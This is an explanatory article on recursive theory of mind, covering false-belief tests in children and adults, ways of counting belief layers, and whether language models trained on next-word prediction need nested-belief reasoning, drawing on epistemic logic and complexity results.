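# Recursive theory of mind in language models: what reasoning about "what they think I think" requires, and whether predicting text needs it

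## Beliefs about beliefs, and models trained to predict the next word

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to other people, and to use those states to explain or predict what people do. It becomes recursive when one mental state is about another, as when Amy thinks that Ben thinks the cake is in the box. People reason this way when they bluff, keep a secret or plan a surprise party, mostly without noticing. Since about 2023, psychologists and computer scientists have argued over whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it too. Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of a text, so there is a further dispute over whether predicting human writing well requires keeping track of who believes what about whom, or whether simpler regularities in the wording are enough.

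### The false-belief test

To test whether a child understands that people act on what they believe, a psychologist has to ask about a false belief. If Max thinks his chocolate is in the blue cupboard, and it is, a child can predict his behaviour correctly just by reporting where the chocolate is. If Max's belief is false, a correct prediction shows, as Bloom and German (2000) explain the reasoning, that the child takes the mental state rather than the state of the world to be the cause of the action.

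Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, built a test on this idea and gave it to children between three and nine. Max puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, somebody moves it to the green cupboard. The children are asked where Max will look for it when he comes back. The right answer is the blue cupboard, but most two- and three-year-olds confidently say the green one. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) simplified the story for children with autism. In their version, the Sally-Anne task, Anne moves something that Sally has put away. Many tests for language models imitate this task.

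Passing the false-belief task requires more than understanding that beliefs can be false. Bloom and German point out that the child must also follow two characters through a story, realise that Sally could not have seen the chocolate being moved, and remember both where it was and where it is now. A child can fail by getting any of these wrong.

In 1985 Perner and Wimmer extended false-belief tests to beliefs about other people's beliefs. In their story, John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park. Later somebody tells each of them separately that the van has moved to the church, but neither learns that the other has heard. The child is asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream, and the correct answer is the park. To answer correctly, the child has to recognize what *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, a study that used the story with autistic children, describes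 as one character's ignorance of the other's knowledge.

The van is at the church, and Mary believes it is there. A child who answers with the van's location or with Mary's belief will therefore say "church". Only John's belief about Mary's belief gives the answer "park", so a right answer is fairly informative, while a wrong one is less so because either mistake could produce it.

A version with three hiding places separates the two mistakes. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) uses a story about a brother and sister, Murat and Ayla. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her through the window, but she does not notice him. While both children are away, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. The test question is where Ayla thinks Murat will look.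 The answer "TV stand" gives the chocolate's real location, and "toy box" gives the place where Murat believes it is. The correct answer is "drawer", because Ayla thinks Murat still believes the chocolate is there.

The 72 five- and six-year-olds answered correctly 17% of the time. Of their wrong answers, 65% matched Murat's own belief and 29% matched reality. So most of the children who failed were already reasoning about a belief, but not yet about a belief about a belief. This may not hold generally, because Arslan and colleagues cite preliminary results from another group in which children of the same age mostly gave the answer that matched reality. Children usually begin to pass spoken tests like Max's at around four, and tests like the ice-cream van story one to three years later.

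In all of these stories the right answer is the first place mentioned, a weakness that matters more when the respondent is a machine. Experimenters do guard against inattention. In the study with autistic children, for instance, a child got the nested question only after passing a memory question and a reality question. But a respondent could answer all three questions correctly with a crude rule: name the last place if the question is about where the thing is now, and the first place if it is about the past or contains the word "think".

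### Counting the layers

The order of a question is the number of belief layers in it, but researchers disagree on where to start counting. O'Grady and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, note that most studies of adults count the mental state of the person who answers, whereas studies of children leave it out. For "I think that Mary thinks it is raining", those studies of adults would count two states and the studies of children would count one.

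Tests for language models have inherited both ways of counting orders. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the respondent, so its questions run from where an object really is, at order zero, to a chain of beliefs held by four named agents, at order four. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) counts the respondent, so a "sixth-order" statement in its test, MoToMQA, has five layers besides the reader's own. Some of those five may not be beliefs, because Street and colleagues did not control for whether a statement concerned thinking, knowing or feeling.

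The mismatch in numbering easily leads to mistakes. Street and colleagues equate orders 0 to 4 in HI-TOM with their own orders 2 to 5, which matches five orders to four (HI-TOM's question about reality has no counterpart in their test). The mismatch can also make the same result look like a disagreement. O'Grady and colleagues describe earlier work on adults as finding a marked drop after four levels, while Street and colleagues, citing largely the same experiments, write that adults manage five orders.

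From here on, the order of a belief excludes the person answering the question. A nested belief is a belief about somebody's belief, so it is second order or higher.

| Question | Order, without the respondent | Order, with the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the cake? | 0 | 1 |
| Where does Amy think the cake is? | 1 | 2 |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is? | 2 | 3 |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is? | 3 | 4 |

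Even a consistent count of levels can overstate how deep a question is. O'Grady and colleagues examined the Imposing Memory Task, the standard story test for adults and the model for MoToMQA, and found that in 13 of its 50 questions about mental states, the mental states did not form one unbroken chain. In one supposedly fourth-level item, Simon imagines that Betty wanted to marry Edward, but that Edward really wanted to marry Susan, whom Jim would have liked to marry. The sentence has four mental verbs, but it splits into three separate claims about what Simon imagined somebody wanted. Each claim is only two levels deep, and a reader can check them one at a time.

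*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a question's order from its effective order, which is the number of different story events needed to settle its successive belief layers. Even when the chain of beliefs is unbroken, the effective order can be lower than the order.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the tokens so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z_i*, its probability is

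P(*i*) = exp(*z_i*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training consists of showing the model an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. More exactly, the training procedure minimises the average of −log P(next token | all tokens before it).

That formula has no term for beliefs. A story like the one about Ayla and Murat might end "Ayla thinks that Murat will look for the chocolate in the", where the next word is "drawer". The model scores the same for giving "drawer" a high probability whether it worked out what Ayla failed to notice or learned that stories like this tend to end with the first location.

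Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, because the probability of a longer phrase is a product and logarithms turn products into sums. Suppose the model gives "drawer" a probability of 0.6 and "toy" a probability of 0.2. The natural logarithms are about −0.51 and −1.61, and the difference of 1.10 corresponds to a ratio of three to one in favour of "drawer". A researcher can therefore measure how strongly the model favours one word over another without having it generate any text.

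Street and colleagues scored true-or-false statements in this way. One complication is that "True", "true" and "TRUE" are different tokens with the same meaning, so they added up the probabilities of all the spellings of each answer and took the share that went to "true":

P(true) / (P(true) + P(false)).

A share above one half counted as the answer "true".

A model with only this training is a base model, and it simply continues text. If a user types a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests with suitable responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings of the model's responses to make the kind they prefer more likely. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and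 programming.

Chatbots have all gone through some such further training, so a chatbot's right answer about Ayla might be partly due to that training. Base models offer a cleaner test of what text prediction requires, and so do matched pairs such as Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, two of the five models that Street and colleagues tested. These two have the same size and initial training, and differ only in that Flan-PaLM also went through instruction tuning.

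### Right answers, the route to them, and what prediction requires

People who argue about theory of mind in language models are often arguing about different claims. One is that a model answers questions about beliefs correctly. Another is that it does so by internally representing nested beliefs, such as what Ayla thinks Murat believes. A third is that predicting human text requires such representations.

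Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, blame much of the disagreement over whether these models have theory of mind on a confusion between matching people's behaviour and matching the computation behind it. A person sees actions A and infers mental states M using a mental procedure f, so f(A) = M. A model uses its own procedure f′ to infer M′. Comparing the answers shows whether M′ = M, but does not settle whether f′ = f.

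Hu and colleagues give the example of a program that stores the products of many pairs of numbers in a table. It gives the right answer for every pair in the table, but it has not learned to multiply. If somebody adds an entry each time it fails, its score will keep going up, but it still won't be learning to multiply. Hu and colleagues worry that something like this happens with commercial models, because developers can keep training them on the test questions they got wrong. They recommend testing openly available models that stay fixed.

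Their other example is the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead and sets the child before a mirror. If the child reaches for its own forehead and not for the glass, it has recognised itself. An engineer could build a robot with one rule: if a red dot is in view, move the arm to the forehead. The robot would pass, but we need not conclude that it recognises itself. The test is still a decent one for children, because they do not come with that rule built in. In both this test and the ice-cream van test, how strongly a pass counts as evidence depends on what other ways the respondent has of reaching the right answer, and a model trained on a large share of the internet has many.

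On this reading, the findings conflict less than they seem to, and both sides can be right. Claims that models have theory of mind rest mostly on answers that match people's, while claims that they lack it rest mostly on altered versions of the tests, which researchers use to try to show that the model reached its answers in a way that people do not. Street and colleagues have changed how they describe their own results. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, they wrote that the best models had developed "a generalised capacity for ToM", although they were more guarded in their conclusion. In the abstract of the journal version, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026), they dropped that phrase and described models performing tasks that require higher-order theory of mind. They also now cite Hu and colleagues in the introduction on the lack of consensus.

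Hu and colleagues favor judging models by their computation. That seems right for anyone who wants to predict how a model will behave on untried stories. But they require the *same* computation that people use, which is stricter than the question here demands. A model could represent nested beliefs, such as what Ayla thinks Murat believes, through a procedure quite unlike a human one, and it would fail their test. Researchers also disagree about what computation people use. On the classic account, people hold a rough theory of how mental states produce actions and use it to infer the state from the action. Others propose that people simulate the other person with their own decision-making, or go directly from visible cues to a mental state.

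Altered stories are also an imperfect test of theory of mind. Hu and colleagues discuss a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label. Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label and believes that the bag holds chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she should believe that it holds popcorn. A model that still answers "chocolate" might be unable to reason about beliefs, or it might have missed that Sam can see through the bag, which is a gap in its understanding of physics and tells us little about its theory of mind. People also do worse on such altered versions. It is just as possible for a model to give the right answer without reasoning about beliefs. For example, it may predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens.

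Whether predicting human text *requires* nested beliefs is a separate question, which Hu and colleagues do not take up. Such text does contain them. He and colleagues quote a fourth-order example from the television series *Friends*: "They don't know that we know they know we know". If no system could predict such material well without representing the beliefs, then a model that predicts it well must represent them, and we could conclude this without examining its internals. But finding nested beliefs in a model would not show that prediction requires them, since a simpler method might also have worked. A model that lacks them would not settle the question either, because it may predict poorly in the passages where they matter.

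## What a nested-belief question requires a reasoner to work out

The amount of reasoning a nested-belief question requires depends on both the story and the number of times the word "thinks" appears in the question.

1. Amy puts a cake in a box while Ben and Carol watch.
2. Carol goes out. Amy and Ben move the cake to a tin.
3. Ben goes out too. Amy moves the cake to the fridge.

A reasoner may need to use a different event to work out each level of a nested belief. For example, Amy thinks the cake is in the fridge, because she put it there. She thinks Ben thinks it is in the tin, because it was there when he left. She thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is in the box, because Carol had only seen it there, and Amy and Ben were both present when Carol left.

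Now suppose that nobody leaves, and all three watch the cake go into the fridge in plain view of one another. The same question, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?", now has the answer "the fridge". Every shorter version of the question, including "Where is the cake?", has that answer too, so a reader who skips all three names will still get it right.

### Counting events instead of words

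You and colleagues turn this difference into a number. Let *q* be a question that names a chain of *k* people, and let *x* be the thing they have beliefs about, here the place of the cake. Take the chain one name at a time: Amy, then Amy and Ben, then Amy, Ben and Carol. At each stage, find the latest event that settles the belief in question. If *s_j* is the number of the event that settles the belief for the first *j* names, the effective order is

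r(*q*, *x*) = |{*s_1*, *s_2*, …, *s_k*}|,

where the bars mean "how many different members". In the original story *s_1* = 3, *s_2* = 2 and *s_3* = 1, so r = 3. That equals the number of names, and the question has full effective order. If everyone watches the last move, all three values are 3 and r = 1.

An event settles a question about one person's belief if it formed that belief. For a chain of beliefs about beliefs, the first person must have witnessed the event, and each person in the chain must have either shared it openly with the next person or watched them during it. The order of the names matters. If Amy watches Carol open a tin and Carol doesn't notice her, the event can settle what Amy thinks Carol thinks, but not what Carol thinks Amy thinks.

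Effective order can fall below the number of names in three ways, which You and colleagues call subsumed perspectives, idle gaps and reported mental states. A perspective is subsumed when an added person relies on the same event as the person before. If Ben stays for the move to the fridge, his layer and Amy's both depend on that move. An idle gap is a stretch in which people see different things but nothing happens to the cake. For example, Carol leaves after the first event, Ben does the washing-up and leaves, and Amy then moves the cake. Ben stayed longer than Carol, but both last saw the cake in the box, so both their layers place it there. A reported mental state is a remark that settles several layers at once, as when Ben tells Amy that he and Carol both think the cake is in the box. When You and colleagues audited HI-TOM, the test with questions up to fourth order, these accounted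 for 54%, 33% and 13% of the lost layers, respectively.

The definition from You and colleagues covers only what people see or hear. It leaves out degrees of doubt and beliefs that people infer from indirect clues. If Carol came home and found the box empty, she would guess that somebody had moved the cake, and she might well guess that Ben knew about it. Most readers would attribute that inference to her, but the definition doesn't cover it.

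### A shortcut that needs no beliefs

The cake story has full effective order, yet a reasoner can answer every question about it without considering anybody's beliefs. The reasoner only has to give the cake's location when everyone named in the question was last together (the co-presence rule). This gives the box for Amy, Ben and Carol, the tin for Amy and Ben, and the fridge for Amy alone. All three answers are correct, and the rule requires only a record of where the cake was and who was present at each point.

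You and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, full effective order does not establish the minimum computation that a respondent uses. The rule is not contrived, since TimeToM, an existing aid for language models, works in much the same way. As Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mind the Perspective*, TimeToM lists the times at which each named character had access to events, keeps the times they have in common, and turns the nested question into a first-order question about those times. Lei and colleagues object that this never represents one character's belief inside another's view, which their own method, RecToM, is meant to do.

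The rule works in stories where people leave and don't come back, everyone in a room can see who else is there, and nobody passes on news afterwards. In these stories, who was together at an event determines every chain of beliefs about it. The rule can fail only in a story where people differ in how much they can see of each other.

Suppose that after the second event Carol slips back in, sees the cake in the tin and leaves again. Ben watches her from the hallway without her noticing, and the cake stays in the tin. Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is in the tin, because he saw her look. But Carol thinks Ben thinks she thinks it is in the box, because as far as she knows, he has no idea that she looked.

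| Way of answering | Ben thinks Carol thinks | Carol thinks Ben thinks she thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the beliefs | tin | box |
| Co-presence rule | box | box |
| Co-presence rule, counting the hallway as "together" | tin | tin |
| Where the cake really is | tin | tin |
| Carol's own belief | tin | tin |

Ben and Carol were last together at the first event, so the co-presence rule gives "box" for both questions. Counting the hallway as being together would correct the wrong answer but make the other one wrong. Any rule based only on who is named will get at least one question wrong, because both questions name the same two people but have different correct answers.

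A test would need to include both questions. If it asked only what Ben thinks Carol thinks, a respondent using the co-presence rule would get the answer wrong, but one who simply reports where the cake is would get it right.

To answer both correctly, a reasoner has to keep track of who was watching whom, as the event definition above does. Ben watched Carol but she did not watch him, so the peek counts for a chain that starts with Ben but not for one that starts with Carol. Working out from the story that the watching went one way requires taking Ben's perspective and Carol's separately. Once this is recorded, a short program can look it up, so whether the lookup itself counts as "recursive reasoning" is debatable.

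### Beliefs as arrows between possible situations

Logicians have a more general way to write this down. They call each way things might be a "world", and for each person they draw arrows from a world to the worlds that person considers possible there. In a given world, a person believes a statement if it is true in every world their arrows lead to from that one. The original cake story, without the peek, needs three worlds after the third event, and each person has one arrow from each world.

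| World | Amy's arrow leads to | Ben's arrow leads to | Carol's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake in the fridge | fridge | tin | box |
| Cake in the tin | tin | tin | box |
| Cake in the box | box | box | box |

The cake is really in the fridge, so the reasoner starts there. Amy's arrow leads from the fridge back to the fridge, Ben's leads from the fridge to the tin, and Carol's leads from the tin to the box. So Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is in the box. A fourth name in the question would add one more arrow to follow, but the table would stay the same size.

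The arrows have to obey some rules if they are to describe anything like belief. The usual set is called KD45, after the names of its four axioms:

- K: people believe what follows from their beliefs. If Ben believes that the cake is in the tin, and that the lid is on if the cake is in the tin, he believes the lid is on.
- D: nobody's beliefs contradict each other.
- 4: whoever believes something also believes that they believe it.
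- 5: whoever does not believe something believes that they don't.

KD45 does not require beliefs to be true, which is why van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, chose it over S5, a logic often used for knowledge, in which whatever a person knows is true. In S5, Max could not still believe that his chocolate is in the blue cupboard after somebody has moved it. KD45 is still an idealisation, because people who obeyed it would see every logical consequence of their beliefs and would never be wrong about what they believe. Van de Pol and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the logic is plausible enough for their purpose.

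Axioms 4 and 5 also affect how layers should be counted. Lei and colleagues show that reconstructing a character's perspective from inside that same perspective changes nothing, so "Amy thinks Amy thinks the cake is in the fridge" repeats "thinks" but requires only one layer of reasoning. "Carol thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks" can't be shortened this way, because Ben's perspective comes between the two mentions of Carol.

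The arrows can also represent chains that have no end. Just after the first event there is only one world, the one with the cake in the box, and each person's arrow leads from that world back to itself. Amy thinks the cake is in the box, Amy thinks Ben thinks so, Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Amy thinks so, and so on without end. Logicians call this common knowledge (or common belief, if it might be false). It has infinitely many layers, but one world with three loops describes all of them, and so does the statement that the three friends watched together in plain view, so nobody has to work through the layers one by one. You and colleagues rely on the same idea when they treat people who openly share an event as a single group.

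### When people are unsure about each other

Everyone in the cake story is certain of what they believe, even when they are wrong, but people are often unsure. If Amy doesn't know whether Ben noticed Carol at the tin, or whether Carol noticed Ben, she needs to assign probabilities to these possibilities.

The standard tool for one person acting under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The decision-maker cannot see the full state of the world, so they give each possible state a probability, revise the probabilities after each observation and choose the action with the best expected result. For deeper levels of theory of mind, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, point to an extension called the interactive POMDP, in which the unknown state includes the other people. Amy's uncertainty then covers pairs: a state of the world *s*,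 and a model *b* of Ben. After she observes *o*, she revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule,

P(*s*, *b* | *o*) ∝ P(*o* | *s*, *b*) × P(*s*, *b*).

Each model of Ben contains its own probabilities, including probabilities over models of Carol. The nesting has to stop somewhere, and it stops at a model of someone who does not consider other minds.

The number of possibilities can grow exponentially with depth. If Amy considers *m* possible versions of Ben, and each of those considers *m* possible versions of Carol, there are *m*² combinations. At depth *k* there can be up to *m^k*, so at depth four, three candidates per layer give up to 81 combinations and ten give up to 10,000. Amy can reduce the number by dropping unlikely candidates or noticing that several versions of Ben have the same picture of Carol. False-belief stories like the cake story take little computation partly because nobody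 in them is in doubt, so *m* is 1 and there is only one combination at any depth.

### What makes the general problem hard

Work on dynamic epistemic logic, which adds events to the diagrams of worlds and arrows, suggests that the number of layers is not what makes reasoning about beliefs hard in general, even though *m^k* grows so fast.

In this logic, an event is itself a small diagram of everything that might have happened, with arrows for what each person thinks happened. When Amy and Ben move the cake to the tin, the two possibilities are that they moved it and that nothing happened. Carol's arrow leads to "nothing happened". Updating the story means combining every existing world with every possibility that could have occurred in it. The cake story starts with one world and has two moves with two possibilities each, so it ends with at most 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 worlds. Three of them are the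 rows of the table above. In the fourth, Amy takes the cake straight from the box to the fridge, and no arrow from the real situation leads there. With *e* possibilities per event and *u* events, the number of worlds can grow by a factor of *e^u*.

The general problem is then to decide whether a statement such as "Amy believes that Ben believes the cake is in the tin" is true after a series of events, given a starting diagram. Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proved that this kind of checking is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems in a reasonable time. An efficient method does exist when every event is a public announcement, so the difficulty arises when some people miss events.

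Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, then asked which features make the problem hard, by limiting them one at a time and in combination. Limiting the number of belief layers did not help. Even with one layer and one person, the problem is NP-hard, which rules out an efficient general method if the usual conjectures are right. The only limit they found that helped was keeping both the number of events (*u*) and the number of possibilities per event (*e*) small. The running time is then *e^u* multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the input. They conclude that the difficulty may lie in reasoning about change rather than in reasoning about minds.

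Bolander and Lequen (2020), in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*, later settled most of the cases that this left open and showed that all of those were intractable. Even with fixed numbers of people, basic facts, belief layers and possibilities per event, the problem was still intractable as the series of events grew longer.

This conflicts less with the *m^k* count than it may seem. In the logic problem, the starting diagram is given, so more complicated nested beliefs make the input longer. In an interactive POMDP, the reasoner has to build the nested beliefs layer by layer.

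These are worst-case results, and the worst cases are unlike a simple story about a cake. Bolander and Lequen's proof uses a long series of events to encode a computer's run. Van de Pol and colleagues think that people in ordinary life consider only a few changes and a few possibilities at a time, but they say this needs testing. They also warn against confusing intractability with difficulty for people. Deep nesting could still be hard for someone with a limited memory. Their results don't fully rule out nesting as a source of intractability, because their PSPACE proof used several people, and with one person they could prove only NP-hardness.

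None of this is an obstacle for simple stories. Once somebody has listed the events and who witnessed them, the procedure of You and colleagues needs at most one backward pass through the list for each name, so three names and three events require at most nine checks. General limits on computation therefore don't explain a wrong answer to the cake question, though the way a particular respondent computes may still matter.

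### Steps in sequence

The arrows have to be followed in order, because where Amy's lead determines which of Ben's to follow. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass every token of a text through the same fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it have computed, so the number of layers limits the length of a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. A longer story does not raise this limit, because the network processes all the story's tokens in parallel, one layer at a time.

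A language model can do more steps of computation in sequence if it writes out its reasoning, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next pass through all its layers. A 60-layer network that answers at once (direct answering) has about 60 steps in sequence before the first word of its answer. If it first writes 500 tokens of reasoning, it has up to 30,000. It can also write down an intermediate result, such as "Ben left before the cake went into the fridge", and read it back later. Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out a long chain of text like this before they answer.

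Direct answering could work for nested beliefs, since four or five arrows are few compared with dozens of layers. A network could also save steps by combining Amy's and Ben's arrows at the same time as Carol's and Dan's, then joining the two results. Eight names would take three rounds this way. The event definition of You and colleagues requires even less computation, since a network can find the event that settles the full chain without first finding the events for the shorter ones. The fixed stack of layers does limit what a network can do in general, but for chains as short as those in the usual tests, it remains open whether training produces a network that does the steps correctly.

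### Deciding how deep to go

In the examples so far, a question has named the people whose beliefs the reasoner must work out. In conversation, listeners usually have to decide for themselves whose beliefs to consider. Someone who hears "I'm sure Carol has no idea" must judge whether it is worth considering what the speaker thinks Carol thinks, or what the speaker wants the listener to believe about what Carol knows.

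Wagner and colleagues divide theory of mind into two steps. A reasoner first decides how many layers to consider, including whether to consider other minds at all, and then works out the beliefs at that depth. Considering more layers takes time and effort, and doesn't always help. People who cooperate can often rely on shared habits and hardly think about each other's beliefs, while deeper reasoning is more useful in competition. A reasoner may miss a deception by considering too few layers, or see malice in a friendly partner by considering too many.

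They object that the wording of tests for language models reveals the depth. To check, they took 100 random examples from HI-TOM and 100 from FANToM, a test made of conversations that characters join and leave, and asked three OpenAI models only for the order of each question. GPT-4o identified it correctly for 92% of the HI-TOM questions, and for all of them when it could reason in writing first. On FANToM it scored 86% without written reasoning and 92% with it. The older GPT-3.5-turbo got about half right or fewer. All the scores were the same with or without the story, so the question alone was enough to identify the order.

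That supports the complaint, since a test cannot measure whether a model chooses the right depth if the model can find it by counting verbs. It does not show how well models choose when the wording gives no clue, and the models tested are now old. Wagner and colleagues also point out that a model might name the right depth but stop one layer short when answering.

The number of belief verbs in a question is not always the best depth to reason at. If Amy, Ben and Carol all watched the cake go into the fridge, a sensible reasoner would notice this and answer "the fridge" without working through the layers. A good test of the first step would have to reward that shortcut, and also detect when a reasoner still uses it after Carol has peeked into the tin.

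## How many layers people manage

How many layers of belief people can track matters because researchers judge models against human scores and because people wrote the text that models learn to predict. If most people lose track after two or three layers, a model can match them without going deeper, and writers can't count on readers to follow more.

### A drop after the fourth layer

For years the standard evidence came from the Imposing Memory Task, which Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall introduced in 1998. Participants heard five short stories and then chose between pairs of statements. Some statements concerned what the characters thought or wanted, with varying numbers of layers, while others tested memory for plain facts, with more facts in the harder ones. According to *The lazy mindreader* (van Duijn, 2016), the 77 participants made few extra errors as the number of layers rose to four,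 but many more at five. Their errors on the memory questions showed no such jump. Most later papers place the same jump at level six because they include the respondent in the count, which Kinderman and colleagues did not.

Dunbar (2008), in *Mind the Gap; or Why Humans Are Not Just Great Apes*, says that about two-thirds of adults reach their limit at or below the fifth order. His count includes the respondent's own layer, so the fifth order involves four others. He draws partly on *Perspective-taking and memory capacity predict social network size* (Stiller and Dunbar, 2007), which found that skill at perspective-taking questions explained the size of a person's innermost circle of friends better than memory did. The task therefore seems to measure something socially important, though not necessarily how many layers a person can handle.

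Besides the broken chains in 13 of the 50 mental-state questions, O'Grady and colleagues found seven questions that nobody could answer from the story. In one story, Sam asks his colleague Henry the way to a post office, and Henry sends him to the street where it used to be. One question is whether Henry, a known prankster, wanted to play a trick, but the story doesn't include enough information to tell.

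Van Duijn examined an unpublished study by Rachel Brown that used this story and told participants to answer "false" whenever they lacked evidence. By that rule, "Henry knew Sam believed he knew where the Post Office was" should be false, because nothing in the story shows that Henry thought about what Sam believed. The answer key lists it as true, and 8 of the 25 participants lost the point. Some of them may have lost track of the three layers, and others may have been following the instructions.

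The mental-state questions were also harder to parse. O'Grady and colleagues counted a median of two embedded clauses in them and none in the memory questions, so grammar may explain part of the jump in errors at five layers. Broken chains make a question easier than its label suggests, while complex grammar and unanswerable items make it harder, so the jump is weak evidence about where the human limit lies.

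### Success at seven layers

O'Grady and colleagues wrote four new stories to avoid these faults. They filmed each one twice, once with actors playing the scenes and once with a single narrator. Their 66 participants, all students, watched a story as often as they liked, then answered each question by choosing which of two further clips matched the story. The questions went up to seven layers, and control questions had equally long chains of something other than mental states, such as possession. The two options differed as little as possible. In one four-layer question, they differed only in whether Stephen knows that Elaine knows how Bernard feels about dating her.

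The students got about 90% right, with no reliable drop up to the seventh layer. They also did as well on mental states as on the controls. Their confidence did fall as the layers increased, but when actors performed the options, they did not replay the clips more often for deeper questions about mental states. O'Grady and colleagues compare this to vision, which takes a great deal of computation but feels effortless. (Jones, Trott and Bergen later repeated the test with text only.)

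If each extra layer added just a 3% risk of a mistake, a person's accuracy would fall from 90% at one layer to about 75% at seven. Accuracy that does not fall could mean that people handle seven layers with ease, or that they answer the deep questions without processing all seven.

### Blocking the partial chains

In *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?* (2023), Wilson, Hruby and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities. They noticed that a respondent can often ignore some of the names in a question and still answer it correctly. In one older story, four people are waiting for a job interview, and Gavin boasts and belittles the others. The question is what Gavin knows that Peter understands that Fiona supposes that Gavin knows that Sophie thinks. The right answer is that Gavin should be less condescending. A reader who considers only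 what Sophie thinks will also pick it, as will one who starts from either end of the chain and stops anywhere along it. Wilson and colleagues call these shortened versions partial chains. In a nine-layer question from the same line of research, 14 of the 16 partial chains lead to the correct answer.

They wrote two new stories in which most partial chains of beliefs lead to a wrong answer. In one, Peter leaves a drawing in a box in the garden while his family watches, then goes indoors. Mary hides it behind a bush while Mum, Dad and Gran watch. The wind then blows it under the car while Mary isn't looking. Mum goes inside. Dad tells Mary to take the drawing to the kitchen, but on the way Gran suggests the study. Peter instead helps Mary put it on a shelf in the living room, and later he hides it in his bedroom. Participants had to say where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran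 thinks the drawing is.

| People the reader considers | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gran | study |
| Dad, Gran | kitchen |
| Mum, Dad, Gran | under the car |
| Mary, Mum, Dad, Gran | behind the bush |
| Peter | bedroom |
| Peter, Mary | living room |
| Peter, Mary, Mum | little box |
| Peter, Mary, Mum, Dad | little box |
| All five (correct) | little box |

In the first study, Wilson and colleagues recruited 76 people online and analysed the answers of the 66 who passed checks on attention and speed. Each participant read two older stories and the two new ones, and answered one five-layer question about each. Every question had seven possible answers, so guessing would give 14% correct. Participants could reread the story while they answered. They got 80% right on the older stories and 17% on the new ones. Offering a $4 bonus for a perfect score made no reliable difference.

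The older stories always came first, so fatigue or confusion might have lowered the scores on the new ones. A second study recruited 74 people, 60 of whom were included in the analysis, and used only the new stories. Half the participants had no bonus or help, and scored 15%. The others could earn a £10 bonus and were told to take their time and use pen and paper if they wished. They also did a practice story and built up to the hard question one person at a time, starting with Gran alone. They scored 45%, with 19 correct answers out of 30 on the garden story and 8 out of 30 on the other. Wilson and colleagues can't say how much of the difference came from the money, the encouragement or the step-by-step questions.

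Even these five-layer questions are easier than they sound. As the table shows, a reader who starts with Peter and stops at Mum has the right answer. The measure from You and colleagues gives the garden question an effective order of three, because putting the drawing into the box settles the last three layers. The co-presence rule also works, since the drawing was in the box when all five were last together. An even cruder rule, "name the first place", works in both new stories. Few people used either rule, or scores would have been higher than 15% and 17%. Some of those who reached 45% might have used one, though, and a language model that has read thousands of false-belief stories is more likely to do so.

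### Why the two results differ

Wilson and colleagues report that more than half of the questions in O'Grady's study and in a 2017 study by Oesch and Dunbar, from which they took their older stories, can be answered correctly using partial chains. They say many of the remaining questions have ambiguous pronouns or leave it unclear what the characters know about each other. Guessing also helps more with two options than with seven, but it can't explain the 80% on the older stories, which also had seven options here.

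This is a good explanation of O'Grady's flat line, but Wilson and colleagues did not test it on O'Grady's films. They compared their new stories only with Oesch and Dunbar's. Besides blocking partial chains, the new stories have more characters and hiding places, and one is more than 50% longer than the older ones. Even with help, adults made mistakes on the two-layer questions about these stories, though many five- and six-year-olds pass simpler two-layer tests. Some of the fall from 80% to 17% is therefore probably due to the effort of following a more complicated story.

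Wilson and colleagues give a formula for how quickly the possibilities multiply. With *A* people, *L* places and *R* layers, there are

*AL*(*AL* − *L*)^(*R* − 1)

combinations of who thinks what about whom. Two people and two places give 4 combinations at one layer and 64 at five. The garden story's five people and seven places give 35 at one layer and about 21.5 million at five. Nobody has to search through all of these, because the story's events rule out nearly all of them. But a reader who forgets whether Mary saw the wind take the drawing has to consider more than one.

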